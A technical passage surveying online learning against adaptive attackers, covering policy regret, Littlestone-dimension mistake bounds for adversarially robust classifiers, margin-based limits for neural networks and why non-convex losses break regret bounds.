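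Apart from logarithmic factors, no rule can in general guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved this for two models and an attacker with memory 1, even if the defender learns after each round what loss either model would have incurred in that round. Their construction gives each model a hidden sequence of losses. In each round the defender incurs the hidden loss of the model it used in the previous round, plus 1 if it has just switched. Since that hidden loss is the same whichever model the defender now uses, the defender can learn about the other model's hidden losses only by switching to it and incurring the extra loss of 1.

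The policy regret in this construction is at least T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T), which is only about 1 after a million rounds. The theorem therefore establishes how fast policy regret must grow but gives little information about its size. Feng and Loh also note that regret of order √T is achievable in an easier case, where the defender sees the losses of all models and the past matters only through a fixed penalty for each switch, such as the expense of retraining.

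### Do attackers forget?

A spammer has little reason to delete an old template, since trying it again takes almost no effort. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, observe that even an attacker who sees only the last few rounds can act in ways that remind her of earlier ones. For example, suppose she uses a severe attack whenever, in the previous round, the defender deployed model A or she used the severe attack. A single deployment of A then leads to a severe attack in every later round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider bounded memory too restrictive because an early move can likewise change what opponents observe and do long afterwards.

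Attackers who learn from the whole record have no fixed memory length. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that against fictitious play, no trial of fixed length reliably reveals how good a choice is. In the game where attack 1 breaks only model 1 and attack 2 breaks only model 2, suppose the defender has used model 1 for 1,000 rounds. A fictitious-play attacker keeps using attack 1 until the defender has also used model 2 for about 1,000 rounds. A 345-round trial of model 2 would therefore record no loss, although model 2 would eventually fail in every round if the defender kept using it. The trial length needed grows with the number of rounds already played.

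Loftin and Oliehoek also prove an impossibility theorem for settings in which no mistake is permanent. If the learner sticks with one choice, its long-run average payoff depends only on that choice, not on what happened earlier. The other player can still keep increasing the time the learner must stick with a choice to find out its value. With ten choices and payoffs between 0 and 1, any learner can then average about 0.32 less than the best fixed choice, and the shortfall approaches 0.5 as the number of choices grows. The paper is about cooperation, but the theorem allows the other player any strategy that meets the condition, including a hostile one.

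### Attackers who would find the worst attack anyway

A long memory does no harm if the attacker would soon find the worst attack on any model that stayed in place. The simplest case is the best-responding attacker in a zero-sum game, where the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. The deployed models lose Σ r(θ_t) in total, and keeping θ throughout would have cost T r(θ), so

policy regret = Σ r(θ_t) − T min over θ of r(θ).

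The earlier bound on robustness limits this difference. Because Σ ℓ(θ, a_t) ≤ T r(θ) for every θ, policy regret is at most R_T. In the blurring game, policy regret is 3.70 − 3.60 = 0.10, while R_T is 0.30. Against this attacker, the defender can keep policy regret small without blocks by using a rule that keeps R_T small.

Arora and colleagues would call this attacker oblivious because the loss r(θ_t) depends only on the current model. Their version of ordinary regret lets the newest attack change with the model, so it equals policy regret here. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) treats the same case in games whose conditions change during play and cites an existing algorithm with policy regret of order √T.

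The argument extends to attackers who need time. Let S be the most damage that the attacker would leave undone over T rounds against any model that stayed throughout. A fixed model θ would then have lost at least T r(θ) − S, and the same inequality gives

policy regret ≤ R_T + S.

For an attacker k versions behind, S is at most k. For fictitious play, S is at most 1, because when θ is the only past model, the attack that would have done the most damage across all past models is the worst attack on θ. A defender using a no-regret rule therefore has low policy regret against fictitious play in a zero-sum game, even though trials of fixed length fail. If the attacker also uses a no-regret rule, S is at most the attacker's regret.

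### When low regret makes attacks worse

The regret bound doesn't help if the attacker would have used weaker attacks against a different defence. Suppose a spammer starts with a crude attack that causes a loss of 0.3 for model A and none for model B. Once B has blocked it, the spammer pays for a stronger attack, which causes a loss of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and uses it from then on.

Over 10,000 rounds, a defender who always deploys B loses about 6,000. This defender has no ordinary regret, because B does better than A against every recorded attack, but has a policy regret of about 3,000, because keeping A would have lost 3,000. A defender who keeps A has an ordinary regret of 0.3 per round, since B would have lost nothing to the crude attack. No rule can keep both kinds of regret low, because low ordinary regret requires switching to B early, and the switch triggers the stronger attack.

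Policy regret isn't clearly the better guide, either. It favours A over B, even though A's worst-case loss is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. A defender who follows it is relying on the spammer to keep using the crude attack, and would have done better with B if the spammer found the stronger attack for some other reason.

The same conflict arises when attackers learn from contact with a defence, for instance when they learn from a filter's error messages why their attempts failed. It also arises when an attacker withholds its best attack, but only if the timing of that attack depends on what the defender deploys. If the attacker would have used that attack on the same day regardless, every comparator would have faced the recorded attacks, and the two kinds of regret are equal.

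The gap is often largest when attackers have their own goals, because a defender can then deter them. Blocki and colleagues give the example of police enforcing a speed limit in a tourist town. Each cell shows the police's payoff, then a driver's.

| Police choice | Driver speeds | Driver obeys |
|---|---|---|
| High inspection | 0.19, 0 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| Low inspection | 0.20, 1 | 1.00, 0.80 |

Low inspection gives the police a higher payoff whatever drivers do, so any rule with low ordinary regret eventually leads to low inspection. Drivers then speed, and the police get 0.20 a day. If the police commit to high inspection on 20% of days, drivers get 0.80 whether they speed or obey. If they obey, the police get 0.94 a day. Each day of high inspection still adds to ordinary regret, because the measure leaves out the speeding that inspection prevented.

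Liu and colleagues make a similar point with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any one round by betraying the other. Players with low ordinary regret end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 a round. If both play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, they earn 0.6 a round, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion to T.

### Temporary attackers

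Blocki and colleagues propose a compromise for defenders who face a series of short-lived opponents, such as tourists or temporary hospital staff with access to patient records. A k-adaptive attacker reacts to what it has seen but periodically forgets everything, so it never has more than k rounds of history. The k-adaptive regret compares the defender's performance with that of the best strategy on a given list when that strategy faces a hypothetical attacker. This attacker repeats the real attacker's behaviour up to the start of the current window and, within the window, reacts to that strategy as the real attacker would have. With k = 0 this is ordinary regret, and with unlimited k the attacker reacts to the whole game.

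If tourists stay for seven days and stop speeding once they have seen heavy inspection, the police do best by inspecting heavily on each tourist's first day and lightly afterwards. Their average daily reward is 0.96 if new tourists start out cautious and 0.88 if they start out speeding.

The games in this theory also let payoffs depend on the outcomes of the last m rounds, since a hospital may suffer more from a privacy violation that follows several others. With N strategies on the list, the method of Blocki and colleagues has a k-adaptive regret per round below

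(m + 4√(N log N)) / T^(1/4).

With m = 7 and ten strategies, the bound takes billions of rounds to fall to 0.1. If the list contains every fixed rule based on the last seven days of high or low inspection, N is 2^128 and the bound is useless in practice. An efficient method for lists of that kind probably doesn't exist, because Blocki and colleagues prove that one would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. With unlimited k, no method works.

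### Markov and Stackelberg games

In a Markov game, each side's moves also change the conditions for the next move, as when a break-in gives an attacker a foothold in a network. Nguyen-Tang and Arora studied policy regret in such games over many episodes of H steps each. For each episode, the defender chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation at every step.

Even if the attacker has limited memory and always responds to the same policies in the same way, it can respond to two nearly identical policies in completely different ways. The defender may therefore have to try every policy. With 2 actions, 10 situations and 5 steps, there are 2^50 policies, or about 10^15.

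Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume a consistent attacker, whose response in a given situation depends only on what the defender's recent policies do in that situation. Under this assumption, the defender can achieve policy regret of order √T. They argue that self-interested attackers have reason to behave this way. The assumption suits a patrol schedule better than a neural network, because retraining a network on one kind of attack can change its behaviour on every kind of input, so little of what the defender learns from one model applies to the next.

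For attackers who remember several policies, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm plays each exploratory policy for a few episodes before it starts collecting data, much as the block rule waits for old models to drop out of the attacker's memory. The √T rate doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, because Feng and Loh let the loss function change from round to round, whereas here the attacker's response rule is fixed. The algorithm must search an exponentially large set of policies, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

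*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to defenders who see only part of what is happening, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The result requires that the attacker's response vary smoothly with the defender's policy and that the defender's observations reveal enough about the hidden conditions. The algorithm keeps one policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and more episodes at a time. Because it rarely switches policies, an attacker with memory m adds only a term of order mH log T to the regret. The algorithm also drops a policy early if the data contradict the forecast used to justify it, which avoids a weakness of fixed blocks. Arora shows that this test is necessary for the algorithm, and also covers attackers whose memory fades geometrically instead of stopping at a fixed point.

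Most work on learning in Stackelberg games, including *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), assumes that followers respond only to the leader's current strategy. In *Responding to Promises* (2024), Hebbar and Langbort instead let followers respond to a weighted average of the leader's past strategies. An attacker of this kind would judge how well a building is guarded by its patrols over recent weeks, not only by tonight's patrol.

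If followers respond to the leader's average strategy over the last B rounds, the leader's regret over T rounds is of order √(BT). If they instead discount each older round by a factor γ, it is of order √(T/(1 − γ)). A memory of 100 rounds or a discount factor of 0.99 therefore multiplies the memoryless rate by about 10. This is policy regret, because it compares the leader with one who always played the same strategy and whose followers responded to that strategy. The leader doesn't need to divide the rounds into blocks, because it changes its strategy gradually and followers respond smoothly, choosing better options with higher probability but never with certainty. The result fails if followers give equal weight to the whole history, as in fictitious play, because old strategies then never lose their influence.

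The leader must also know the payoffs of every type of follower, learn the follower's type after each round, and have an optimisation oracle. Hebbar and Langbort note that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the leader's best strategy, even against a single follower of this kind.

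## How many successful attacks a defender must suffer

Most of the regret bounds so far grow with the number of rounds. The defender can get a much stronger guarantee when one of the available models resists every allowed attack. That model would have zero loss no matter how attackers reacted to it, so ordinary regret and policy regret both equal the defender's total loss. If each attack either succeeds (a loss of 1) or fails (a loss of 0), the total loss is the number of successful attacks. Some retraining rules keep that number below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds are played.

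### Voting among the surviving models

Suppose the defender has a list of N models that each answer yes or no to any input. One of them is fully robust, but the defender doesn't know which. The halving rule has two steps:

1. Answer each input by majority vote among the models still on the list.
2. If the vote turns out to be wrong, cross off every model that voted for the wrong answer.

Whenever the defender makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining models voted for the wrong answer, so removing them at least halves the list. The robust model is never removed, so a defender who starts with N models makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,000 models, that is at most 9 mistakes over any number of rounds, whereas the Hedge bound allows 186 in 10,000 rounds.

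The defender has to deploy the vote rather than a single model. Suppose that one of 1,000 models is robust and each of the others fails on a different input. A defender who deploys one model at a time and replaces it after each failure can suffer 999 successful attacks, while a vote among all 1,000 models would never fail.

### The Littlestone dimension

The log₂ N limit can be far too high. Even if any of the 1,000 models in that example could turn out to be the robust one, the vote would fail at most once. Nick Littlestone found the exact limit for any set of models in 1988. For example, a spam filter gives each message a score from 1 to 1,024 and blocks it if the score is at or above a single cutoff. One of the 1,024 possible cutoffs is right for every message.

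The attacker starts with a message that scores 512. If the defender blocks it, the message turns out to be harmless, and the right cutoff is between 513 and 1,024. If the defender delivers it, the message turns out to be spam, and the cutoff is between 1 and 512. Either way, the defender has made a mistake and 512 cutoffs remain. The attacker keeps halving the remaining range in this way, and after 10 mistakes only one cutoff is left.

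If the defender doesn't randomise, the attacker can work out all ten answers beforehand and choose a fixed cutoff that makes every one of them wrong. The defender therefore makes the same ten mistakes even if the attacker must settle the truth before seeing any answers.

The attacker's plan forms a tree, with 512 at the root, 256 and 768 below it, and so on for ten levels. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes such a mistake tree as the adversary's strategy, because the two branches at each node allow a mistake whatever the learner predicts. The definition has three parts:

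- Each node of a complete binary tree holds an input, and its two branches stand for the two possible answers.
- A set of models H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some model in H gives all the answers along that path.
- The Littlestone dimension of H, written lit(H), is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters.

No deterministic defender can guarantee fewer than lit(H) mistakes, because the attacker can follow the deepest tree and always take the branch that contradicts the defender. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than lit(H) mistakes. For each input, it splits the remaining models into those that output yes and those that output no, then gives the output of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension.

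Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the surviving set by at least one. If the survivors still had the old dimension d, the group that gave the wrong answer would have dimension d too. Joining the two groups' trees under a new root would make a tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d. A defender who can compute the dimension of the surviving models therefore knows how many more attacks could succeed.

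A defender can avoid at most half of the mistakes by randomising. If the attacker walks down the tree and tosses a coin for the true answer at each node, every defender is wrong half the time on average, so the expected number of mistakes is lit(H)/2, or 5 for the filter.

*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) computes the dimension for rules with more than one cutoff. A filter that blocks scores between a lower and an upper cutoff has dimension 18 on 1,024 points, slightly less than the 20 mistakes expected from two separate binary searches. Exact values like this are rare, and computing the dimension of an arbitrary set of models is hard.

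If the score can be any real number between 0 and 1, the attacker can keep bisecting forever. The Littlestone dimension is then infinite, so no defender can limit the number of mistakes, even with only one number to learn. Random messages would cause few mistakes because they would rarely fall in the narrow range where the defender is still unsure, but an attacker can aim every message there. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls sets with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived" for this reason. Hiding the deployed models doesn't help, since a finite dimension is also necessary against attackers who fix their inputs in advance.

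### A live attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, applied this theory to a defender who doesn't know which alterations attackers can make. In their live-attacker model, the defender first trains on clean examples drawn at random from some source. Each round then has four steps:

1. A new example arrives from the same source.
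2. The attacker, who sees the example, its true label and the deployed model, alters the example in any allowed way.
3. The model labels the altered example.
4. The defender learns the true label and can update the model.

The defender never sees the original example. The main assumption is that some model in H correctly labels every allowed alteration of every example.

Under this assumption, the Standard Optimal Algorithm suffers at most lit(H) successful attacks in total. The robust model belongs to H and gives each altered example its true label, so it agrees with the whole record and Littlestone's mistake bound applies. The bound holds for weak attackers, attackers who improve, and attackers who take turns, as long as the robust model resists all of them.

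The bound doesn't limit when the successful attacks occur. Against the filter with 1,024 cutoffs, the attacker might succeed nine times, wait a million rounds and then succeed a tenth time. Until the tenth success, the deployed model has a worst-case loss of 1.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a lower bound, based on how many cutoffs a set of models contains. The threshold dimension of H is the largest k for which there are k inputs in a row and k models that place a cutoff after the first, second, …, k-th input. For some source of examples, whatever rule the defender uses, there is a set of allowed alterations and an attacker that succeeds at least

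log₂(threshold dimension − 1) / 2

times. For the filter this is about 5, half the upper bound.

The construction uses only two original messages, one harmless and one spam. The attacker can give the harmless message any score below the true cutoff and the spam message any score at or above it. The defender must find the exact cutoff to resist every alteration. Collecting more clean data would not help, because the defender already knows both messages and how often each occurs.

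For other sets of models, the two bounds can be very far apart, because the threshold dimension may be as small as the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension. If lit(H) is a million, the theorems guarantee only that the number of unavoidable successes is between about two and a million. Montasser and colleagues leave open which other property of H, if any, determines the true number.

### Running the attacks before release

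The same argument gives a training method, CycleRobust, for a defender who can attack its own models. CycleRobust needs a perfect attack oracle, which takes a model and an example and either returns an allowed alteration that fools the model or confirms that none exists. It also needs an online learner, such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that changes its model only after a mistake.

1. Start with the learner's initial model and a set of m training examples.
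2. Take the examples in order and ask the oracle to attack the current model on each one.
3. Whenever the oracle returns an alteration that works, give it to the learner with the correct label, and continue with the updated model.
4. If the model changed during the pass, go through all the examples again. Otherwise, stop.

The model changes only after a mistake, so it changes at most lit(H) times and training takes at most lit(H) + 1 passes. The final model classifies every training example correctly under every allowed alteration. Li and colleagues' retraining loop also stops when no new attack appears, but it can end with a model whose worst-case loss is 1. CycleRobust avoids this by assuming that a perfectly robust model exists and using a learner with a mistake bound.

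The result also holds for new examples from the same source. At most lit(H) training examples ever caused a change, and removing any of the others would leave the final model as it was. Those others therefore work like a fresh test set, on which the model made no errors. If k = lit(H), the share of new examples on which an attack can succeed is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2k).

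For the filter with 1,024 cutoffs, about 3,400 training examples bring this share down to 1% with 95% confidence, and CycleRobust needs at most about 37,000 calls to the oracle.

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is usually intractable. A defender with an imperfect attack program can instead run the live game against that program and keep the first model that withstands enough attacks in a row. With lit(H) = 10, a model that withstands 540 in a row must appear within 5,940 attacks, and its failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This failure rate applies only to the program used in the test, and only if that program doesn't change, so a better attack could still break the model every time.

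### When no model is perfect

If every model sometimes fails, the halving rule can eliminate them all. The weighted majority rule instead keeps every model and halves the weight of those that voted for the wrong answer. Let K be the number of rounds in which some allowed alteration would have fooled the best model, and M the number of times the weighted vote fails.

1. The total weight starts at N. When the vote fails, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was.
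2. The best model loses half its weight at most K times, so its final weight is at least 2^(−K).
3. Therefore 2^(−K) ≤ N(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41(K + log₂ N).

With 1,000 models and K = 100, the vote fails at most 265 times. A milder penalty, tuned to K, gives a bound of 2K + 4√(K ln N) when K is at least 4 ln N. With 1,000 models, this bound is lower than the first only when K exceeds about 540. A defender who doesn't randomise can't reduce the factor in front of K below 2, as Hazan's two-option example shows.

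Montasser and colleagues extend this result to infinite sets of models with finite Littlestone dimension. With enough training examples and a perfect attack oracle, the defender's error under attack is at most twice that of the best model, plus a small ε. The doubling can make the bound useless when the best model is weak. On CIFAR-10, the best models of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of attacked pictures, so if no model in the set did better, the bound would be 108%. For handwritten digits, where their models misclassified less than 11%, it would be about 22%.

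A second method removes the factor of 2 but runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training examples, and 100 examples have about 10^30 subsets. Montasser and colleagues leave open how many times a live attacker can succeed when no model is perfect.

### What the defender has to find out

The bound of lit(H) for a live attacker depends on four things. The defender must

- notice every successful attack,
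- have a copy of the altered input,
- learn its true label, and
- deploy the updated model before the next attack.

The defender doesn't need the original input, a list of allowed alterations or any record of failed attacks. Montasser and colleagues suggest that the model suits systems that run in the cloud or accept remote updates, if someone can detect attacks afterwards.

Partial feedback weakens the bound. If the defender notices each success independently with probability q, it notices at most lit(H) successes, and the expected total is at most lit(H)/q. For the filter, a one-in-ten chance of noticing each success raises the limit from 10 successes to 100 in expectation. An attack that nobody could notice, such as a quiet theft of data, can succeed any number of times.

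Slow retraining also increases the number of attacks that can succeed. If k more attacks can succeed before each updated model goes live, the limit becomes (k + 1) lit(H). For example, if a filter's limit is 10 mistakes and a spammer can get 99 more messages through before each update, the spammer can deliver 1,000 messages.

Under the halving rule, one mislabelled attack can make the defender permanently cross off the robust model, and the bound then no longer holds. Weighted majority can recover because it never removes a model, but each wrong label counts as one more failure of the best model.

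### When the defender also sees the original input

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studied a defender who gets more feedback but faces an attacker with more freedom. The attacker chooses the original inputs as well as the alterations, so nothing comes from a random source. The defender knows, for each input x, the set U(x) of allowed alterations. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker shows the defender an altered input z.
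2. The defender predicts its label.
3. The attacker reveals an original input x that it could have altered into z, together with the true label of x.

| | Live-attacker model (2021) | Robust online learning (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | Random, from one source | Chosen by the attacker |
| Allowed alterations | Unknown to the defender | Known, or on a finite list |
| What the defender learns after predicting | True label | True label and original input |
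| Limit on successful attacks | lit(H) | Adversarial Littlestone dimension |

The adversarial Littlestone dimension also comes from a tree, but each node holds two original inputs that the attacker could alter into the same z. One branch means the original was the first input, with label 0, and the other means it was the second, with label 1. H shatters the tree if, for each path, some model in H correctly labels every allowed alteration of every original on that path. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, and Ashkezari proved that it exactly equals the optimal number of mistakes.

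The proof uses a simpler game in which the defender sees two possible originals, one for each label, and must identify which one the attacker used. The dimension bounds the number of mistakes that a version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes in this game. In the full game, the defender lists every original that could have led to z and uses the algorithm to compare each candidate for label 0 with each candidate for label 1. If some candidate wins all its comparisons, the defender predicts its label. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of these comparisons was also wrong, and the defender uses it to update the algorithm. The bound on mistakes in the simpler game therefore also limits mistakes in the full game.

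The adversarial dimension never exceeds lit(H), because replacing each pair in the tree with a z that the attacker can reach from either original gives an ordinary mistake tree. It can be much smaller. Suppose there are 100 photographs, each in ten versions, and H contains every way of labelling the 1,000 images. The attacker can swap any image for another version of the same photograph. A defender who knows which images belong together makes at most one mistake per photograph, so the adversarial dimension is 100. Without that knowledge, the defender can guarantee only the limit of lit(H) = 1,000 mistakes.

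Knowing the allowed alterations doesn't always help the defender. In the spam filter with real-valued scores, suppose the attacker can change a score by at most 0.01. For any z, a spam message might have started at z + 0.01, or a harmless one at z − 0.01. The defender learns only which side of z the cutoff is on, as if there had been no alteration, so the attacker can still bisect the range of possible cutoffs forever.

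Ashkezari also considers a defender who knows only that the true set of alterations is on a finite list G. The defender runs one copy of the algorithm for each candidate on the list and combines their predictions at random, much as Hedge does. If no candidate gives a dimension above L, the expected number of mistakes is at most

L + O(√(L log|G|) + log|G|).

With 1,000 possible groupings of the photographs and L = 100, this is about 133, leaving out constants. A second rule works even if some candidates have infinite dimension. It takes a majority vote among the copies, drops those that make a mistake, and starts again when none is left. If L is the dimension for the true set, it makes at most (L + 1) log₂|G| mistakes. In the photograph example that is about 1,007, slightly worse than treating all 1,000 images as unrelated.

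When no model is perfectly robust, a defender who randomises can achieve an expected regret of order √(LT log T), and no defender can do better than order √(LT). This removes the factor of 2. The comparator's loss here counts every round in which any allowed alteration would have fooled it, whereas in ordinary regret it counts only the rounds in which the recorded attack would have. For L = 10 and T = 10,000, the upper bound is about 960, or nearly 10% per round, again ignoring constants. The method also has to run about T^L copies of the algorithm (10^40 in this example), one for each guess about the rounds in which it should update.

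The original is the hardest part of this feedback to provide. Someone who reports a spam message can label it, but if the spammer wrote it from scratch, there may be no original to reveal. Ashkezari asks whether a defender could do without the original. The live-attacker bound partly answers this, because its proof doesn't rely on the examples being random. Without the original, the limit is at most lit(H), though for the photographs this is ten times as high.

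### Networks with finite precision

A neural network with real-valued inputs and weights can act as a filter with a single cutoff, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) point out in *Online Learning of Neural Networks* that even one artificial neuron with one input has no uniform limit on mistakes.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the dimension finite. A network with p parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(pb) different settings, and the halving rule then makes at most pb mistakes. For a single 16-bit cutoff this is a useful limit of 16. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters it is

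10^9 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^10.

An attacker who succeeded once every second would take about 500 years to reach that limit. The true dimension may be lower, because many settings produce the same behaviour, but nobody knows its exact value for such a network. The halving rule would also require a vote among 2^(1.6 × 10^10) networks, which no computer could carry out.

### Margins

A margin condition, which requires every input to stay some distance from the boundary between the two labels, gives a finite limit on mistakes without counting parameters. For instance, if no message scores within 0.001 of the right cutoff, an attacker using bisection can force fewer than ten mistakes.

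The classic result concerns the perceptron, a rule for training a single neuron. Suppose each input x has length at most 1 and a label y of +1 or −1, and some vector u of length 1 satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every input, where γ is the margin. The perceptron starts with the weight vector w = 0, predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and adds yx to w after each mistake.

Now let the attacker add a change of length at most ε to each input, with ε smaller than γ. An altered input z has length at most 1 + ε and satisfies y⟨u, z⟩ ≥ γ − ε. The limit on the number of mistakes M follows in three steps:

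1. Each mistake increases ⟨w, u⟩ by at least γ − ε, so after M mistakes it is at least M(γ − ε).
2. When the prediction is wrong, y⟨w, z⟩ is not positive, so adding yz increases the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)². After M mistakes, w has length at most (1 + ε)√M.
3. Since u has length 1, ⟨w, u⟩ can't exceed the length of w. Hence M(γ − ε) ≤ (1 + ε)√M, and

M ≤ (1 + ε)² / (γ − ε)².

For γ = 0.1, the limit grows quickly as the attacker's reach approaches the margin:

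| Largest change ε | Limit on successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 163 |
| 0.05 | 441 |
| 0.08 | 2,916 |
| 0.09 | 11,881 |
| 0.10 | None |

The number of inputs to the neuron doesn't appear in the formula, and the defender doesn't have to know γ or ε. The feedback is the same as in the live-attacker model. However, a tiny change to each pixel can add up to a large change overall. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.001, about a tenth of a typical pixel's value on this scale, gives a change of length 0.1, which equals the whole margin.

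### Margins in deeper networks

Daniely and colleagues looked for similar limits for networks with several layers. The neurons in these networks output only +1 or −1, according to the sign of their input. Practical networks use smoother functions, but the results extend to any function that agrees with the sign outside the margin.

A margin in the first layer alone makes the limit on the defender's mistakes finite, but possibly too large to be useful. The first layer's neurons divide the input space into regions, and the later layers give each region a label. The margin limits how many regions can contain an input, so a defender can learn the regions and then their labels. But some networks can label the regions in every possible way, and the defender may then have to make a mistake in each one. With ten-dimensional inputs and a margin of 0.01, there can be at least 30^10 such regions, or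 about 6 × 10^14.

The limit improves if every neuron in every layer has a margin of at least γ. Daniely and colleagues show that a small sample of neurons can then replace a whole layer. They draw neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights in the next neuron, and take a majority vote. Because the next neuron has a margin, about 1/γ⁴ neurons are enough to reproduce its output. Repeating this backwards through L hidden layers leaves about 1/γ^(4L) neurons in the first layer. Learning each one takes about 1/γ² mistakes, as with the perceptron, so the total is of order 1/γ^(4L+2).

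The limit also improves if the correct label depends on only k directions in the input space, even if that space has many more dimensions. A first-layer margin then gives a limit of order (1.5/γ)^k / γ². The table shows all these limits for γ = 0.1 and two labels, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Network | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 100 |
| Label depends on 2 directions | 22,500 |
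| Label depends on 5 directions | 76 million |
| Margin everywhere, 1 hidden layer | 1 million |
| Margin everywhere, 2 hidden layers | 10 billion |
| Margin everywhere, 10 hidden layers | 10^42 |

With two hidden layers, the limit is close to the one obtained by counting the bits of a billion-parameter network. Daniely and colleagues don't know whether the exponential growth with depth is unavoidable. They also assume that the defender knows the margin. Otherwise, their method's limit is raised to the fourth power, so a limit of a million becomes 10^24.

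Attacks reduce the margin here just as they do for the perceptron. If an attack changes the input by less than the first-layer margin, no first-layer neuron changes sign, so the rest of the network receives the same signals. The correct network is therefore robust to such attacks, but the defender has to learn it from inputs closer to the boundaries. For one hidden layer with γ = 0.1, attacks of length 0.05 raise the limit from a million to about 86 million.

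If the attacker can also corrupt some labels, the expected regret is of order √(MT) up to logarithmic factors, where M is the limit without corruption. If M is a million, it takes 100 million rounds for the average regret to fall to 0.1 per round. Daniely and colleagues' method tracks at least (1/γ)^(1/γ) candidate predictors at once, which is 10 billion for γ = 0.1. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve similar limits.

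*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies models that write an answer one token at a time. It treats the whole generation process as a single set of models and bounds the Littlestone dimension of that set. Most of its results assume that the step producing each token has finite Littlestone dimension, so they cover a neural network only if limited precision, a margin or some other condition makes that dimension finite.

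## Why neural network losses break the regret bounds

Defenders retrain large networks by taking gradient steps on recorded attacks or by refitting to all of them, not by taking a vote over every possible setting of the weights. The regret bounds for these two methods are far smaller than the mistake bounds for deep networks, but the proofs of these regret bounds depend on properties that neural network losses lack.

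### Convexity in the weights

The proof for online gradient descent starts from a property of convex losses. For any comparator u,

ℓ(θ_t, a_t) − ℓ(u, a_t) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(θ_t, a_t), θ_t − u⟩.

Even a network with one input x and one weight in each of two layers violates this inequality. Its output is f(x) = w₂w₁x. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1 and the loss is the squared error, (w₂w₁ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0. A convex loss would also be 0 at their average, (0, 0), but this loss is 1 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so with u = (1, 1) the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. A defender who starts gradient descent at (0, 0) and sees this example in every round never changes the weights and has a regret of T after T rounds.

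Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 equivalent orderings. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights over all these orderings would give a network at least as good as the original. But every neuron in the averaged layer has the same weights, so the layer can do no more than a single neuron. The loss therefore can't be convex if the network needs more than one neuron in that layer.

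Gradient descent can also get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the model is a number θ between −2 and 2 and the same attack arrives in every round. The loss has a local minimum of 0.5 at θ = −1 and a global minimum of 0 at θ = 1, and it rises to 0.9 between them. A defender who starts at −1 stays there because the gradient is zero. Its regret is 0.5T, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. For a convex loss with slopes of at most 2, the bound GD√T would be 800. The defender gets stuck even though the attacker never adapts and the defender has full information about the loss.

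### Steep gradients and distant models

The bound GD√T also requires a limit G on the length of the gradient and a limit D on the distance between models. In the two-weight network, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is 2(w₂w₁ − 1)w₂. It is 12 when both weights are 2 and 1,980 when both are 10, so no single G works for all weights. Depth makes this worse, because in a chain of ten layers with one weight each, all equal to 2, a small change in any weight changes the output by 512 times that amount.

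The defender can restrict every weight to a range such as −1 to 1, which limits the gradient. But the greatest distance between two networks with p weights is then 2√p, or about 63,000 for a billion weights. Even with a gradient bound of G = 1, the regret bound exceeds T for the first 4 billion rounds. The losses must also stay between 0 and 1, but cutting them off at 1 makes the gradient zero for the models that fail worst, so gradient descent can't improve them.

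### Why the defender has to randomise

Refitting with a penalty on large weights has low regret for convex losses. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2019) uses a single neuron to explain why this fails without convexity. The neuron has one weight w between −1 and 1 and outputs max(wx, 0), the ReLU function that many modern networks use. In the simplest version of the example, the attacker sends x = 1 or x = −1, the correct output is always 1, and the loss is the squared error.

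| Weight | Loss on x = 1 | Loss on x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

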